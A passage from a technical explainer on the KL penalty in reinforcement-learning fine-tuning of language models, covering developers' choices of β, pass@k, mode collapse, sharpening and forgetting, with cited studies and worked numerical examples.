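In theory the policy doesn't have to move nearly that far. If the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time, the filtered model solves it every time at a divergence of 4.6 nats, however long the solutions are. Training probably moves the policy further because it can't pick out correct solutions one by one. It teaches general habits, such as checking each step, which change the wording of every response. A smaller β would address much of this objection without removing the penalty.

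Removing the penalty saves memory and computation. A reference policy with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, and the software has to run every response through it.

The main practical argument for keeping the penalty is stability. Ma and colleagues, whose unconstrained runs collapsed, conclude that designers who want the highest possible score should replace the KL penalty with another constraint. They tested one by having the reference model correct the policy's responses during training with DAPO, a method that has no KL penalty. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model trained this way scored on average 30.8% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with DAPO alone. The corrected responses also serve as extra training examples, which may account for part of the gain.

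The penalty also gives training a unique optimum, whereas at β = 0 the result depends on where training starts and how it proceeds.

### What developers do

Developers are divided on whether to use the KL penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 and Cursor's Composer 2 among the large-scale recipes with KL regularisation, and MiniMax-M1 and Mistral's Magistral among those without it. Lambert's examples without the penalty also include GLM-5, whose developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's later models from Kimi K2 to K3, which have no reference policy.

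Lambert's team measured the trade-off for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has β = 0. The team saw training become less stable when the agent took more than ten turns, but not when it took fewer than five. Lambert concludes that for agents like these, the more urgent problem is the gap between the policy that samples the text and the one being trained. Developers increasingly limit that gap instead of the distance from the starting model.

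Developers who keep the penalty often make it very weak. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as a common choice, and Lambert gives 0.05 as the current setting in open-instruct, an open training library. With a pass-or-fail reward and β = 0.05, the exact solution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁰, or about 500 million, enough to raise a success rate of one in a million to 99.8%. At these settings the penalty hardly limits how often the policy should be correct, so it mainly influences which correct answers the policy gives.

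Other designers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, as Zhang and colleagues did in their experiments on regularised policy gradients. If training reached its optimum before each replacement, m rounds at β would give the same policy as one round at β/m. Suppose β = 1 and the original model succeeds 10% of the time. Its success rate would be 23% after one round, 45% after two, 69% after three and 94% after five. In this ideal case the policy would still approach the filtered model. In practice, if one round drops a correct method, the new reference policy lacks it too, and later penalties won't restore it.

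### Success on one attempt and on many

Researchers measure the loss of diversity on checkable problems with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a test is the average over its problems. Suppose a test has two problems:

| | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
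|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 98.1% |
| Trained model | 95% | 0.1% | 47.6% | 53.1% |

The trained model is much better for a user who asks once, but someone who can check 64 answers and keep a correct one does better with the base model.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models in 2025, in experiments cited by both Dymetman and Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. Training on verifiable rewards raised the success rate on a single attempt, but the chance of at least one success in many attempts grew less and sometimes fell below the base model's. Matrenok and colleagues call the underlying change sharpening, meaning that training concentrates probability on solutions the model could already find easily.

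The exact solution of the penalised objective multiplies the odds of success on every prompt by the same factor, which is greater than 1, so it raises pass@k on every prompt for every k. If pass@k falls below the base model's, either the policy is not the exact solution or the problems differ from those used in training.

Pass@k also doesn't measure variety directly. A model that had memorised one correct solution to each problem would have a pass@k of 100% for every k. Lost variety lowers pass@k on problems where a model's most common approach fails, because nearly every attempt then fails in the same way.

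### A network that cannot represent the solution

In Dymetman's explanation, the network may be unable to represent the filtered model, but it can easily represent a policy that repeats a few correct answers. As β falls, a small advantage in correctness outweighs any difference in closeness to the reference policy, so training favours the few safe answers.

Dymetman illustrates this with an experiment small enough to calculate exactly. A response consists of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and it is correct if the first token equals the last. Nine of the 27 possible responses are correct, and the reference policy gives a correct response about 35% of the time. When the policy being trained chooses the third token, it has access only to the second, not the first.

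| β | What the trained policy produces |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 37% of the time, the rest spread over many responses |
| 0.2 | 000 63%, 111 20%, 222 14% |
| 0.1 | 000 97% |
| 0.05 | 000 99.3% |

The filtered model gives about 49% of its probability to the six correct responses other than 000, 111 and 222, while the trained policy gives them almost none at β = 0.2.

The network's handicap explains the drop from nine correct responses to three, but not the further drop to one. A policy with this handicap can be correct every time and still use three responses, for example by always beginning and ending with 0 and varying the middle token. If it gives 000, 010 and 020 in the reference policy's proportions, it is just as correct as a policy that always gives 000 and closer to the reference policy, so it has a higher J_β at every β. The further drop must therefore come from gradient ascent stopping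 short of the optimum.

Another of Dymetman's tests supports this reading. With the handicap removed, the policy could represent the filtered model, but training at a small β still collapsed. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Designers who want a small β may therefore get better results by lowering it gradually.

In the same experiment, the handicapped policy that minimised Dymetman's preferred divergence, KL(filtered model ‖ π), stayed much closer to the filtered model. But it was correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference policy. When the network can't represent the filtered model, designers have to give up either variety or correctness, and their choice of divergence determines which.

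### Equal rewards and unequal answers

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective itself often causes the loss of diversity, even with a perfect network and unlimited computation. With graded rewards and a weak penalty, a tiny difference in reward makes one response far more likely than another. At β = 0.001, if two responses are equally likely under the base model and one scores 0.1 higher, it becomes e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely as the other.

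When all correct answers get the same reward, the optimal policy keeps them in the same proportions as the reference policy, so lowering β doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

They tested this by asking a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for a random number, either 1 or 2, and giving a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, the model ended up giving only one number in all but one of the ordinary runs. That number was usually 1, which was more likely under the base model.

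This result goes further than their theory. The exact solution would have kept the base model's proportions of 1s and 2s, so unless the base model almost never said 2, complete collapse was a failure of training as well as of the objective. The policy gradient suggests one cause. When each response is a single token, training on expected reward changes each logit at a rate of

π(y) × (r(y) − J)

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 and every other answer is wrong, so the expected reward J is 0.40. Their logits rise at rates of 0.18 and 0.06, so the common answer becomes even more likely relative to the rare one, although both earn the same reward. Once the rare answer stops appearing in samples, a weak penalty is unlikely to bring it back.

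GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the reward. They choose a threshold for a good response and, among the responses above it, pick the one that is most likely under the reference policy, z. Every good response y then receives the reward

r(z) + β × log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

The bonus for rare responses exactly cancels the reference policy's bias toward common ones, so the tilted distribution gives all good responses the same probability. In the number experiment, many training runs using this method produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

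The method depends on a trustworthy reward. In the four-response example at β = 1, with a threshold of 2, responses B, C and D would each have a probability of 28%. The ordinary solution gives D 10%, so if D's high score is a mistake, the method makes that mistake nearly three times as common. Similarly, in long reasoning, a check on the final answer passes nonsense that happens to end correctly. Such texts far outnumber sensible solutions, so giving every passing text an equal probability would produce mostly nonsense. A short training run is unlikely to reach that result, because the policy rarely samples such texts, but the target is still a bad one for readable reasoning.

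The benefits outside the number experiment were modest. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer before training on creative questions, 3.96 after training with GRPO, and 4.14 or 4.62 after training with the new reward, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the largest of these differences is much more than noise. The new reward did clearly raise quality, measured with a separate reward model, from 1.32 with GRPO to 1.45 and 1.60.

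*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability the policy gives that outcome. This moves the policy toward probabilities proportional to the rewards, which would be 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9 in the four-response example. A KL penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse, so if one is added, β only sets how closely the policy should resemble the reference policy.

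### Training for success within k attempts

Matrenok and colleagues keep the penalty but replace the average reward with pass@k. When the success rate p on a prompt rises slightly, pass@k rises at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k−1). If the optimal policy succeeds with probability p*, a correct response at the optimum is therefore worth k(1 − p*)^(k−1) instead of 1. Only the ratio of reward to β affects the solution, so the ordinary objective has the same solution if each prompt has its own coefficient:

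β_eff = β / ( k(1 − p*)^(k−1) )

To find p*, let s be the reference policy's success rate. The odds of success grow by a factor of exp(1/β_eff), so

k(1 − p*)^(k−1) = β × log( [p*/(1 − p*)] / [s/(1 − s)] )

The software estimates s from a batch of the reference policy's responses and solves this equation numerically before training. Take the earlier pair of prompts, which the reference policy solves 1% and 50% of the time, with β = 0.5:

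| | Hard prompt | Easy prompt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 50% | 25.5% | 48.8% |
| Optimal for one attempt | 7% | 88% | 47.5% | 62.5% |
| Optimal for four attempts | 24% | 61% | 42.9% | 82.5% |

In the last row, β_eff is 0.29 for the hard prompt and 2.2 for the easy one. On the easy prompt, the policy stays close to the reference policy because, at a success rate of 61%, at least one of four attempts already succeeds 98% of the time.

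This explains why ordinary training raises the chance of success within many attempts by less than it could. It doesn't explain why that chance would fall below the base model's, because even the policy optimal for one attempt beats the reference policy on both prompts.

Matrenok and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, an open model with no prior reinforcement learning, on competition mathematics. They tested both on AIME 2026, which is newer than either model. After ordinary training, the improvement over the starting model shrank as the number of attempts grew. Optimizing for two or four attempts usually gave a smaller improvement on one attempt but did better with many attempts. They saw the same pattern with DPO when they adjusted its β for each prompt.

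The method also matched an existing algorithm for pass@k that has to sample at least k responses to every prompt throughout training. The new method needs only one response per prompt after the initial estimate of s, which added at most 5% to the training time.

They also applied the idea to GRPO with no KL penalty, changing the rewards instead of β, on programming problems where the reward was the share of tests passed. Training for several attempts again did better when many attempts were allowed, although the theory assumes a penalty. With pass-or-fail rewards, multiplying each prompt's reward would have no effect in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any multiplier.

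### Correct answers compared with the model's own preferences

The word "sharpening" also has a narrower meaning. In Mittal and colleagues' work, it means making a model favour the responses it already considers likely, without any information about whether they are correct. They isolated this effect by training one copy of a model to maximise its original log probability and others on correct answers. The table gives the percentage scores of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three sets of competition problems at the end of training:

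| Training | AIME 2024 pass@1 | AIME 2024 pass@16 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@16 | HMMT 2025 pass@1 | HMMT 2025 pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 45.6 | 27.6 | 40.0 | 9.4 | 21.1 |
| Sharpening only | 12.0 | 23.3 | 19.9 | 25.6 | 4.9 | 10.0 |
| Correctness, β = 0.01 | 36.9 | 56.7 | 29.3 | 48.9 | 12.1 | 26.7 |
| Correctness, β = 0.0001 | 45.3 | 71.1 | 35.8 | 56.7 | 16.0 | 32.2 |
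| Correctness, no penalty | 40.9 | 66.7 | 32.2 | 52.2 | 16.6 | 32.2 |

Sharpening failed because shorter responses have higher total probabilities, so the model learned to write shorter and shorter ones. Information about correctness adds something that the model's own probabilities don't contain.

Training on correctness also raised success within 16 attempts on all three tests, with or without a penalty, so a loss of coverage isn't inevitable. On an easier test, MATH-500, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without a penalty improved from 58.3% to 66.9% on one attempt but only from 87.5% to 87.9% within 16. This result is much closer to the pattern Matrenok and colleagues describe.

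Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a model has learned to solve new problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of solving it within 16 attempts but is almost certain to solve it within 1,000. The gains may also have a simpler cause. Mittal and colleagues' sharpening run, when stopped early, also raised pass@16 on AIME 2024, from 45.6% to 60.0%. Sharpening shortens responses, so the original model may have failed some problems because its responses reached the length limit.

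The very weak penalty gave the best results on both AIME tests, but its advantage over no penalty is small. AIME has 30 problems a year, so 4.4 points is a little over one problem. The comparison with β = 0.01 is more convincing, because the stronger penalty did worse on every measure in the table. All these scores depend only on final answers, so they don't measure whether a penalty keeps the reasoning readable.

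### Staying close without a penalty

Training without a penalty doesn't necessarily take the policy far from where it started. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared GRPO at β = 0 with supervised training on the same new tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot controller on picking up a can. They then tested abilities outside the training, such as the language model's general knowledge and programming. At the same level of success on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their old abilities, while the supervised models lost much more.

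To find out why, they built a small version of the problem that they could train to completion. They trained a network to recognise pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, then trained it further to answer each picture of a digit with any digit of the same parity. For an 8, it could answer "2", "4" or any other even digit, so many different policies were perfect. KL(π_ref ‖ π), measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The objective's direction, KL(π ‖ π_ref), explained 93%, and no measure of change in the weights or internal activity explained more than 58%. In the language models, KL(π_ref ‖ π) explained 71%.

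Shenfeld and colleagues also used the digit task to test cause and effect. They worked out which perfect policy was closest to the original network and used it to label the digits for supervised training. A network trained on those labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. The solution's closeness to the original network therefore protected the old ability, regardless of the training method.

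Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the base model because the policy learns from its own responses, which are already likely under that model. On the science questions, GRPO and a simpler method that only reinforced the policy's correct answers gave similar results. Two methods that used answers from other models or people caused more forgetting, including one that also learned from incorrect examples. So the reduced forgetting came from training on the policy's own samples, not from punishing mistakes.

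Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the closest always-correct policy that the network can represent. If this held exactly, designers would get the filtered model, or the closest the network could come to it, without a penalty, and collapse would not be a problem. But the proof assumes that each training step keeps the correct responses and fits the network to them as well as possible. The logit calculation shows that small gradient steps can behave differently, because they favour correct answers that are already common. In the number experiment, the model collapsed even with a penalty.

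Nobody yet knows why a large divergence on a new task damages old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest interference between the network's internal representations or a limit on its capacity, but they tested neither explanation. They also didn't study the largest models, or reinforcement learning that reuses older samples, which is common in large training runs. Their language-model experiments compared reinforcement learning with supervised training. They didn't compare training with and without a penalty, so the results don't show how much more of the old abilities a penalty would have preserved.
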